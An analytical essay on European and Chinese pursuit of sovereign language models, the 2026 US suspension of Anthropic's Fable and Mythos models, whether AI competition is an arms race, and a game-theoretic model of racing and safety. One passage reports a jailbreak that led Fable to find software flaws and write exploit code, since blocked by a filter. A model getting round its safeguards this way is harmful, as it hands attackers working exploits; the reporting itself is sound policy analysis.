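In April 2023, civil servants in the German economy ministry prepared two state secretaries for a video call with companies about large models. BMWK's internal briefing, *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), warned that Germany and Europe could fall behind and become ever more dependent on American models, and that this "acutely" threatened digital sovereignty. A month earlier, the federal government had told parliament that it saw no such acute danger in Germany's lack of computing power. The two statements concern slightly different things, but the ministry seems to have been more worried in private than the government was in public.

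The officials listed only economic harms. German companies would lose part of the value chain, have to share sensitive data and find it hard to change suppliers, and people trained in Germany would leave. The officials feared that German firms would become mere users of products from large American corporations, "which then set the rules". They did not mention war, hacking or a foreign government switching off a model.

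They also wanted companies to pay. One aim of the call was to win over board members, because in many firms only the technology managers had understood how important the models were. Federal funding was doubtful, so the state secretaries were not to mention a public contribution unless a company raised it. According to their talking points, there was still time to catch up, but it would run out. Ten months later the government turned down the LEAM data centre, and its task force was still warning in November 2026 that time was running out.

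### Profits, language and data

All three governments wanted to keep income from AI in their own countries. Macron promised to "create champions" for this reason, and the city of Beijing gave subsidies for the same reason. In August 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that Europe was sending skilled workers abroad and paying a high price for imported AI, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026).

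A home-grown model serves this motive only if people buy it, and even then part of the income goes abroad to pay for chips. Aleph Alpha found few buyers, and Mistral's data centres run on Nvidia hardware. A company can also earn money from AI without its own model. Sweden's Legora, which sells AI tools to law firms and builds on other developers' models, is worth about €6 billion, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026).

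The German officials mentioned language only in passing, as one of several things that Germany could not influence without its own models. Language matters more to small countries. According to *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), models tend to do worse in languages with few dictionaries and text collections. Estonia spends almost €1 million a year on such resources and Lithuania almost €10 million. In 2022, Spain allocated €1 billion over five years, partly because it wants to dominate AI services in Latin America. French and German have far more text than Estonian, so American models already write them well. Language is therefore a weak reason for France and Germany to train a model from scratch.

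Data protection was a bigger concern in Berlin. The briefing said that companies using American models would be "forced" to share even sensitive business data. But a home-grown model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this, because data protection depends mainly on who runs the model and which government can give that company orders. A German manufacturer can run Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers without sending any data to China, while a customer who uses a Mistral model through Microsoft's cloud still relies on an American company.

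### Security, prestige and control

European officials emphasised security more as models became better at finding flaws in software. In June 2026 Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that a country that did not help shape the technology "could very quickly end up among the victims" (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). Possible military uses add to the concern. A defender needs to find flaws before an attacker with a better model does, so an adequate model may not be enough. Security is therefore the strongest reason to want a frontier model, and neither France nor Germany has one.

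Ministers rarely admit to spending money for prestige, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. It includes France's target for its universities' world rankings and the German research ministry's aim to lead in generative AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since said that Europe must not leave the leading role to China and the United States, Deutschlandfunk reports. A good model does bring prestige, but the government may not have planned for it. DeepSeek's privately funded R1 did more for China's reputation than any model from a public institute.

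Only China openly sought to control the content of models' output, and its licensing rules serve this purpose. It had already formally set out a doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" in 2010, which combines infrastructure on Chinese soil, domestic technology and control of content (Sarkar, 2026, *Searching for European Alternatives*). Domestic models suit this purpose better than foreign ones because the state can summon or punish a company in Hangzhou but not one in San Francisco. Its control is weaker abroad, where anyone can download the weights of a Chinese model and retrain it.

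### Fear of being cut off

In 2023 China had more reason than France or Germany to fear losing access to American technology. The United States already restricted chip exports to China, and OpenAI did not offer its services there. So in 2024 the city of Beijing asked for foundation models that were "independently controllable".

In Europe the fear grew more slowly. Sarkar examined 22 decisions by European public bodies to move away from the dominant office software and operating systems. Before 2020 they mostly wanted to save money or avoid being tied to one supplier. Later they increasingly cited digital sovereignty, and in 2025 Copenhagen and Aarhus also cited uncertainty about the American administration. Sarkar chose prominent cases rather than a random sample, but the German briefing from 2023 fits the pattern, since the concern in it was still about suppliers rather than governments.

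American government measures had already cut some users abroad off from digital services. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The French AI and Digital Council gives both examples in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting unlikely.

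### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

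The letter cited national security without giving details. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if the tests were sound, foreign attackers could get elsewhere nearly everything the order kept from them.

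The French council thought that the United States instead wanted to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The timing fits the official explanation better, since the order followed the Amazon report and ended after Anthropic had fixed the problem. However, that explanation does not explain well why the ban applied to foreigners, since American criminals could use the jailbreak too.

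Allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost its access, and the order interrupted talks about giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU had to negotiate with the White House as well as with Anthropic.

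On 26 June the US government let more than 100 selected American organisations use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

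The order proved that a cut-off was possible, but it was a poor test of whether a European model would have helped. Customers lost only the two best models and could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which was probably stronger than anything Mistral sold. A European model would matter much more if the United States withdrew all its models at once, or withdrew them for years.

### What European governments concluded

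The European Commission responded cautiously at first, with its spokesman saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also took the order as a sign that Europe needed more technology of its own. A few days later, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the G7 summit that the United States and the EU should be "strong partners in AI" (Newswav, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*). The Commission thus wanted both more independence and continued access to American models.

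French ministers stressed independence. Barrot warned in August that whoever controls the most powerful models has a "kill switch" and could use it to coerce or punish Europe. Germany's plan of 2 November aimed both to secure access to the leading foreign models and to help set up at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030, according to DCNews.

The order changed speeches more than spending. The Commission had published its large package for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order. It had also already planned to support AI gigafactories. In July it invited bids to build up to seven of them, two more than it had first planned, with €10 billion of public money.

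### Build the models or build on them?

By September, EU leaders were moving away from frontier models. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could succeed by using AI in factories, hospitals and farming even if others built the leading models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive, said it was wishful thinking to hope to build a competitive European frontier laboratory.

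Mistral's Arthur Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". He argued that Europe was repeating its mistake with the internet, where it had built applications and left the platforms to others. By his figure, European companies now pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year. He also thought AI would make them more dependent than the internet had. Nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, but the owner of a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it, which harms every application built on it.

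Mensch's best point was that the developer of an open model still decides whether to release another, when, and under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral-Chef*). Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, also wanted Europe to control the whole chain from models to applications. He gave the example of software development, where companies increasingly spend money on American models instead of local salaries.

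Mensch's argument also applies to his own company. Cornelißen points out that, for a firm in Cologne, a model from Paris is still somebody else's model, although European law is a real advantage. On 26 October, Mistral's customers were still waiting for the weights and licence terms of Large 4. Mensch also needs capital, because Mistral wants to increase its computing capacity sixfold in the coming year. A European laboratory reduces Europe's dependence only if its models are good enough for customers to choose.

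The strongest argument against building European models is that Europe cannot compete with the United States on any budget it is likely to spend. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe that Europe can develop models that compete with American ones like Mythos. He would secure access to American models through contracts, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. An article from the Brussels university VUB also calls a competitive European model impossible, mainly because the best models help to improve themselves.

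Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford prefers smaller, more efficient models for a different reason. If the gap is only a few percentage points, she doubts that closing it is worth the cost of an all-out race (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Her argument holds only if the gap stays small, and the VUB article predicts that it will grow. If the VUB article is right, Europe will find it harder to catch up but will also lose more by relying on a small model.

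The case for applications is weakest on access to models. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable running in June, because the company had to obey the US government. Only Röttger's trade threats would put pressure on Washington, and all 27 EU members would have to agree on them. Customers who have already downloaded an open model can keep using that version. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing weights, and wanted several European suppliers. Junestrand also has a commercial interest, since Legora would gain little from public money spent on a European laboratory.

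Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, published a proposal for a middle course called "AI latency". Europe would keep the staff, machines and factories to make a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, instead of building a frontier model now. Germany already has part of this capacity in the SOOFI team and the Munich data centre it used. The plan would work less well if the United States also stopped selling chips, and engineers who have never trained a very large model might not manage it in an emergency.

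By late November von der Leyen had moved closer to the position of Mensch, who had spoken to EU leaders at their first summit discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November. She said that Europe might be behind on frontier models and "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She added that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". Her emphasis had changed, but she still wanted industry to adopt AI faster.

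### Why Ecosia left Mistral

Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, found that customers had to choose between quality and sovereignty, though Mensch has denied this. In May 2026 it replaced most of its American AI with AI from Mistral, a European supplier. Ecosia said in *Our AI just got even better* that it wanted independent European technology "not subject to political whims".

Ecosia left Mistral about five months later. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, said that Mistral's models were a year behind the competition and that its servers had repeatedly been overloaded. He concluded that Ecosia was too large a customer for Mistral, according to Punto Informatico's *Ecosia abbandona Mistral, delusa dalla qualità dei modelli AI*. He also objected to French nuclear power and to Mistral's international investors. Ecosia moved to Melious, a German company that offers open models, including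 the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Kroll said that costs fell by almost half and quality improved.

Mistral offered Ecosia early access to Large 4, but Kroll did not seem inclined to reconsider. The new model might have resolved the complaint about quality, but probably not the one about cost, since it was far more expensive per task than the best Chinese open model.

Ecosia kept some of its independence. Kroll later said he was choosing open models rather than Chinese ones, according to Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*. Melious sends requests to European data centres, so neither Washington nor the Chinese government can switch off the current versions by ordering their developers to stop serving Europe. But Ecosia lost a supplier that might one day have given it some influence over the next model. For a single company, that benefit is distant, while the lower bill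 is immediate. If most European customers make the same choice, Mistral will have less money to spend on catching up.

### What European independence would cost

Estimates of the total cost differ widely, largely because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €18 billion | EU (its upper figure) | Sovereign AI |
| €115 billion over ten years | CCIA Europe | Sovereign AI |
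| €422 billion over ten years | European Commission, June 2026 | Chips, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software |
| At least €500 billion | Von der Leyen, November 2026 | Technological sovereignty in general |

The first two figures come from ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members are mostly American companies, had a reason to make independence look expensive, because its members gain if Europeans keep buying from them. But its estimate of €115 billion comes to €11.5 billion a year, and Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about four months. If independence includes a competitive frontier laboratory, even this estimate is probably too low.

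Von der Leyen gave the largest figure, €500 billion, after the Dublin summit, along with about €30 billion for the seven gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. All seven would cost roughly as much as Amazon's one data centre for Anthropic in Indiana. The €500 billion is less than two years of what European companies pay American suppliers, which Mensch puts at €260 billion a year. But those payments cover a great deal of ordinary software and cloud storage, which customers would still have to buy if Europe had its own models.

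The EU has not settled who would pay for European models. According to a note prepared for the Dublin summit, investors from outside the EU often step in when European ones cannot finance large, risky projects (InfoCom, *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI*, 2026). The note also included the question of how public demand could support European suppliers. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Macron wanted Europe to give its companies "their first big contracts". Such contracts could replace the income Mistral lost when Ecosia left, but unless Mistral's prices fall or its models improve, taxpayers would then be paying the extra cost that Ecosia refused to pay.

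## Is the competition an arms race?

France, Germany and China have not been in an arms race with one another over language models. All three governments were mainly trying to catch up with American companies, and France and Germany cooperate on AI more than they compete. It is harder to say whether the United States and China are in an arms race, because they are military rivals, each responds to what the other does, and the best models can now find software flaws that an attacker could use.

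### What scholars mean by an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military capability in response to each other. The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a stricter definition in 1979, which Paul Scharre of CNAS applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under Wallace's definition, military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more states at once, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25 percent. Standard examples are Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

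Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for a rapid build-up. A state that modernises its forces is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular competitor in mind. Scharre thinks military AI better fits the looser idea of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. His example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

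### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, put this kind of reaction into mathematics between the world wars. If x and y are the arms of two states, his equations are

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Here *dx/dt* is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The number *k* measures how strongly that state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The number *g* covers all its other reasons for arming, such as ambition or an old grievance. The second state's corresponding numbers are *l*, *b* and *h*.

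Suppose a and b are both 0.2, and g and h are both 10. If neither state reacts to the other, k and l are zero and each state's arms settle at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. If k and l are 0.1, they settle at 100, so the rivalry has doubled them. If k and l are 0.3, k·l is greater than a·b, so the arms never settle, and both states keep building until they run out of money or go to war. Rising spending is poor evidence of an arms race, because a state that ignores its neighbour will still build up to 50 for its own reasons.

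If one state is reacting to another, its spending should rise faster after the other's has risen, even after allowing for its other motives. Testing for this requires figures for many years, and language models do not have a long enough history. Yearly figures from 2023 to 2026 give only three changes per country, and each equation has three unknown numbers, k, a and g. Some combination of these would fit almost any three changes exactly, so a good fit would not be evidence of a reaction.

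The equations also leave out third parties. American developers can be added as z, with m for the strength of the reaction to them:

dx/dt = k·y + m·z − a·x + g

If two governments both react to American companies, their spending rises together even when k is zero, meaning neither reacts to the other. This is a serious problem when comparing announcements from 2023, because ChatGPT had just surprised all three governments at once. Better evidence comes from the reasons officials gave and from what they did after an event in only one country.

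### Whom did the governments react to?

In 2023 officials in all three countries were reacting to ChatGPT and large American companies, and the city of Beijing was also reacting to American chip controls. But France's university clusters and Germany's OpenGPT-X project predated ChatGPT, so spending on them belongs in g, the constant term in Richardson's equations that doesn't depend on what rivals spend.

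The German research minister presented her plan ten weeks after Macron spoke at VivaTech, but the timing is weak evidence that Germany was responding to France. Much of her plan was older spending, and German companies had proposed the LEAM data centre before Macron's speech.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 should be a better test, because it happened in China. Three weeks later, Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. But OpenAI and its partners had presented Stargate, a huge American data centre project, the day after R1 came out, so the dates alone don't show whether France was responding to China or the United States. Macron compared the French sum with Stargate.

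Germany shows the clearest sign of reacting to China. The federal agency SPRIND wants its contest for new AI laboratories to produce companies that could one day compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's contests, said that the global race waits for nobody. Up to ten teams can initially get up to €3 million each, and at most three will reach the final round, which offers up to €15.5 million. Costard does not want them to copy existing models, because he thinks Europe cannot compete with today's Anthropic and needs a new kind of AI. Germany's reaction to DeepSeek is therefore limited to a small civilian programme that responds to the company's products.

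Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, argues that governments invest more in AI when their leaders perceive stronger competition. This fits the French and German record. But Wang chose the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore because all four had expanded the state's role in AI, so the study cannot show that a government without a perceived rival would have spent less. Wang also distinguishes between states that want technological independence for commercial reasons and states that want superiority for military ones. France and Germany belonged mostly to the commercial group in 2023, when their plans were about companies, universities and computers.

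### France and Germany as partners

On 18 June 2026, at the Paris fair where Macron had made his promises three years earlier, the German research centre DFKI and the French public computing institute Inria agreed to set up a joint AI centre. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a "Project Factory" that will turn joint research into prototypes, with companies and universities from both countries taking part. The institutes planned to open offices from July and start the first programmes late in the year.

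The American order against Anthropic probably brought the centre more attention, but it can hardly have led to the centre's creation. The order came only six days before the signing, and the two institutes were already partners. ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse* nevertheless presents the centre as a response to the order.

The two governments went further in July, when they agreed at the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) to find researchers, computing power and investment for a joint initiative on frontier AI. They also arranged for their AI safety institutes to share expertise, and for SPRIND to run contests with a similar agency that France is setting up.

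The frontier initiative seems to have led to the non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and five other EU states launched on 2 December. French officials value the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, but €800 million comes from private partners over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were as fast as H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use three and a half years of that allowance. The laboratory will start with subjects such as models of the physical world and does not plan to make another chatbot.

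German money also supports Mistral, France's best-known developer. *Deutsche Telekom investiert 100 Mio. in Mistral*, published by trend, reports that Deutsche Telekom's investment arm put €100 million into Mistral in November 2026, and that the two companies plan to sell AI to German industry and public institutions.

### The agreement with Mistral and SAP

The best-known joint project went less well. In November 2025 the French and German governments said they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP. *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), sets out the plan. The companies would add AI to public authorities' finance software, automate invoice checks, and build assistants that help civil servants draft documents and help citizens with forms. Ministers from both countries would chair a steering board. All four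 parties would sign a binding agreement by mid-2026, and authorities would introduce the first applications between 2026 and 2030.

They did not sign one by then. In October 2026 the German digital ministry confirmed that it had no current plans to buy from Mistral and would leave the project to the companies, according to Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*. German newspapers called this a withdrawal. A few days later the ministry denied it and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026).

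The government's answer to a parliamentary question in December explains much of the confusion. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026), the government had signed only a non-binding letter of intent to explore closer cooperation. Germany therefore had no contract to leave, but it had let the deadline pass and bought nothing, so it was not the anchor customer that Mistral might have hoped for. SAP and Mistral still work together, and had already planned a multi-year partnership for the German market, which Mistral AI's *KI für Deutschland* (2025) describes.

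Neither the government nor the companies explained what had gone wrong. *德国退出示范项目* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, repeats two guesses from the European press: that Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere had given German authorities another supplier, and that some customers doubted Mistral's models were good enough. The first is plausible, since Gerke notes that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had praised the merger several times.

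If so, Germany preferred a supplier with jobs and a headquarters in Germany, which is ordinary industrial rivalry. France and Germany do not meet any part of the definition of an arms race. They are military allies, neither built its models in response to the other's, and they share laboratories and investors.

### What the armed forces do with the models

France has the best-documented military contract of the three countries. Its armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral, which sets general terms for later orders. The agreement lets the armed forces and related bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services, according to AllMind's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The models will run on French infrastructure, and the ministry can have them trained further on defence data. The agreement builds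 on a cooperation pact from March 2025. The ministry did not publish the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is a large programme or a few software licences.

Less is public about the German armed forces. In February 2025 the Munich defence company Helsing announced that it would develop models with Mistral to help soldiers work with AI on the battlefield. This work is military, but it is a collaboration between a German company and a French one. The German research ministry's planned AI budget for 2023 was 53 percent higher than in 2022. That increase is far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but part of it came from a new way of counting, and the money was for civilian research.

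For China, the evidence comes mostly from research papers and procurement notices. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at Chinese military institutes, had adapted Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, into a question-answering tool for military use called ChatBIT. A year later Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. A tender shows that the military wants a product, but not that the product works or that soldiers use it.

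ChatBIT also weakens the link between national models and military power. If Chinese military researchers can start from an American model, an army can begin using AI without a model from its own country. It may still want one for secret work, or in case the next foreign model is not available to download.

France and China both use language models for military purposes, but there is no public sign that either adopted them in response to the other. They compete for customers and influence, which is not an arms race. Germany and China are slightly closer to one because SPRIND named DeepSeek as a competitor. But SPRIND is supporting civilian start-ups, and Chinese officials do not seem to have responded to German models, so this competition is also economic.

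### The case for a race between the United States and China

In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that governments would treat machine learning as a source of economic and military power, support national champions, block foreign takeovers and eventually enter an arms race. He hoped they would later treat AI as a global public good. He was right about national champions, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha show, and about governments restricting one another's access to technology. His prediction of an arms race fits the United States and China much better than it fits Europe.

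The American government describes the competition over AI as a race, and titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Eight months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended developing AI as capable as humans through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

The argument that the competition is an arms race rests on the possibility that a sufficiently capable system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, for example by disabling an opponent's computers or speeding up weapons research. Each state would then have to try to build one first, because it could not be sure that its rivals were holding back. On this view, a general-purpose model is already part of a country's military capability, even if a private company paid for it and most customers use it for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Nearly all of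 the build-up would therefore fall outside defence budgets. The argument has become stronger since 2023 because models have become much better at finding flaws in software.

The American and Chinese governments also react to each other. According to an article copied on Longterm Wiki, China responded to American chip controls by working harder to make its own chips. When Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, the United States restricted that too.

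Much of the competition between the United States and China is an attempt to slow the other side down. Richardson's arms race equations have no term for this, but Clancy and Naugle include it in their model of AI sovereignty. In their model, each country tries to get more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and may also try to deprive its adversary of them. They think arms races could begin once governments base decisions on how powerful an adversary's AI is compared with their own, which describes American chip policy rather well. But their model is a diagram of causes without numbers, so it cannot show how close the two countries are to such a race.

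### The case against calling it an arms race

Scharre argues that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon. One estimate put the American defence department's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said the department's share was still only about 1 percent. He described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China, in which the military that learns to use the technology best will win.

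CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that AI companies mostly want profits and judge themselves by revenue and market share. It also warns that there are so many statistics on AI that anyone can pick a few to show either country ahead.

Scharre's figures are good evidence against an arms race in Wallace's sense, but less useful against the claim that general-purpose models are themselves a military asset. If the American military doubled its spending on AI in a single year, its total budget would grow by only about 1 percent, far below Wallace's threshold. A dangerous competition could therefore go on for years without showing up in total military spending.

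Scharre accepts that there is a danger of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions because the other might act faster, until people can no longer control the fighting. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading, and nobody could halt a war that way. Scharre expects this change to take decades on the battlefield but to come sooner in hacking, where AI does not have to wait for ships or supplies.

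### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes the other country look like a threat, discourages cooperation and gives developers a reason to hurry past safety checks. In Richardson's terms, such talk raises k while the other side's arms stay the same. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the American belief that China was racing to build superintelligence.

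He is also a co-author of the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, cited the danger of Chinese dominance in an essay against regulating AI for safety. Politicians should ask for better evidence when the people warning of a race would benefit from the subsidies or looser rules that follow. Such warnings can still be true, and the Chinese government does want domestic AI.

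European leaders also speak of a race. "We can win this race and we want to win this race," Macron said in Paris in December 2026, referring to competition from the United States and China (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). He was presenting industrial projects by companies such as Airbus, BMW and Mistral, including chip design and vehicle testing, so "race" here meant little more than economic competition.

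The term "arms race" fits the United States and China better, because each government controls something the other's developers or armed forces need and has already used that control. The two are rivals and react to each other's moves, at least over chips. The evidence of a military build-up is much weaker, since private companies do most of the spending and sell mainly to civilians. "Security dilemma" is the more accurate term for now. That would change if either government began directing its leading developers towards military work, or if AI began to push up its total defence spending by more than 10 percent a year.

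## How could a race between states lower safety standards?

Two developers may both want to test a model properly and still cut the tests short because each expects the other to release first. This can happen even if their governments are not in an arms race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model, and a lot of later work builds on it. The model gives good reason to worry about two closely matched rivals, but much less reason to worry about France and Germany, whose developers were too far behind to put pressure on anyone. Governments can also lower standards by loosening their rules to attract or protect companies, whatever their country's position in the race.

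### The model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team finishes.

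A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival's victory. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity therefore depends on fear of a disaster as well as on hostility. Suppose a government values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a disaster at −1. The safe loss is halfway between the win and the disaster, so enmity is 0.5. If the government values a disaster at −4, enmity falls to 0.2. Even bitter rivals can have low enmity in this sense if both fear a disaster enough.

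### How much safety can the leader afford?

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by going just below s − Δ. That is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because this is the chance that its own AI works safely. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

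s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, that level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. The follower could then win by setting its own safety level just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because losing is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win at just under 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.35 it would get by losing.

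| Lead | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a shorter argument. Strictly, the formula gives the highest level of safety the leader can sustain. A follower that is going to lose anyway can take fewer precautions without being worse off, and the leader might then have to reduce its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removed this ambiguity by adding luck to the race. Its version has only one equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone), and as the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e.

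### What this means for France, Germany and China

When every team's capability is known, only the top two teams affect the result. The leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, because a follower that far behind puts no pressure on it.

Aleph Alpha and Mistral therefore gave American developers no reason to skip tests in 2023, and Mistral's Large 4 was still about eight months behind in 2026. France and Germany also had little reason to race each other, because neither would treat the other's success as a disaster. In the model, a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety when enmity is 0.1. The theory fits the United States and China better, because they are closer in capability and more hostile to each other. But an American developer's nearest competitor is usually another American developer, and those two could lower their safety standards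 without any rivalry between states.

Most national AI programmes aim to close the gap with the leader, which in this model could make disaster more likely. At an enmity of 1, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the risk of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found a similar effect when they modelled computing subsidies in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. If safety measures reduce performance, a subsidy that brings a weaker developer level with a stronger one gives both a reason to cut corners on safety. A very large subsidy to a single developer has the opposite effect, because that developer can win easily and still have plenty to spend on safety. No subsidy that France, Germany or the city of Beijing announced in 2023 was large enough to have either effect.

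### More teams and more information

For their other results, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
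| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

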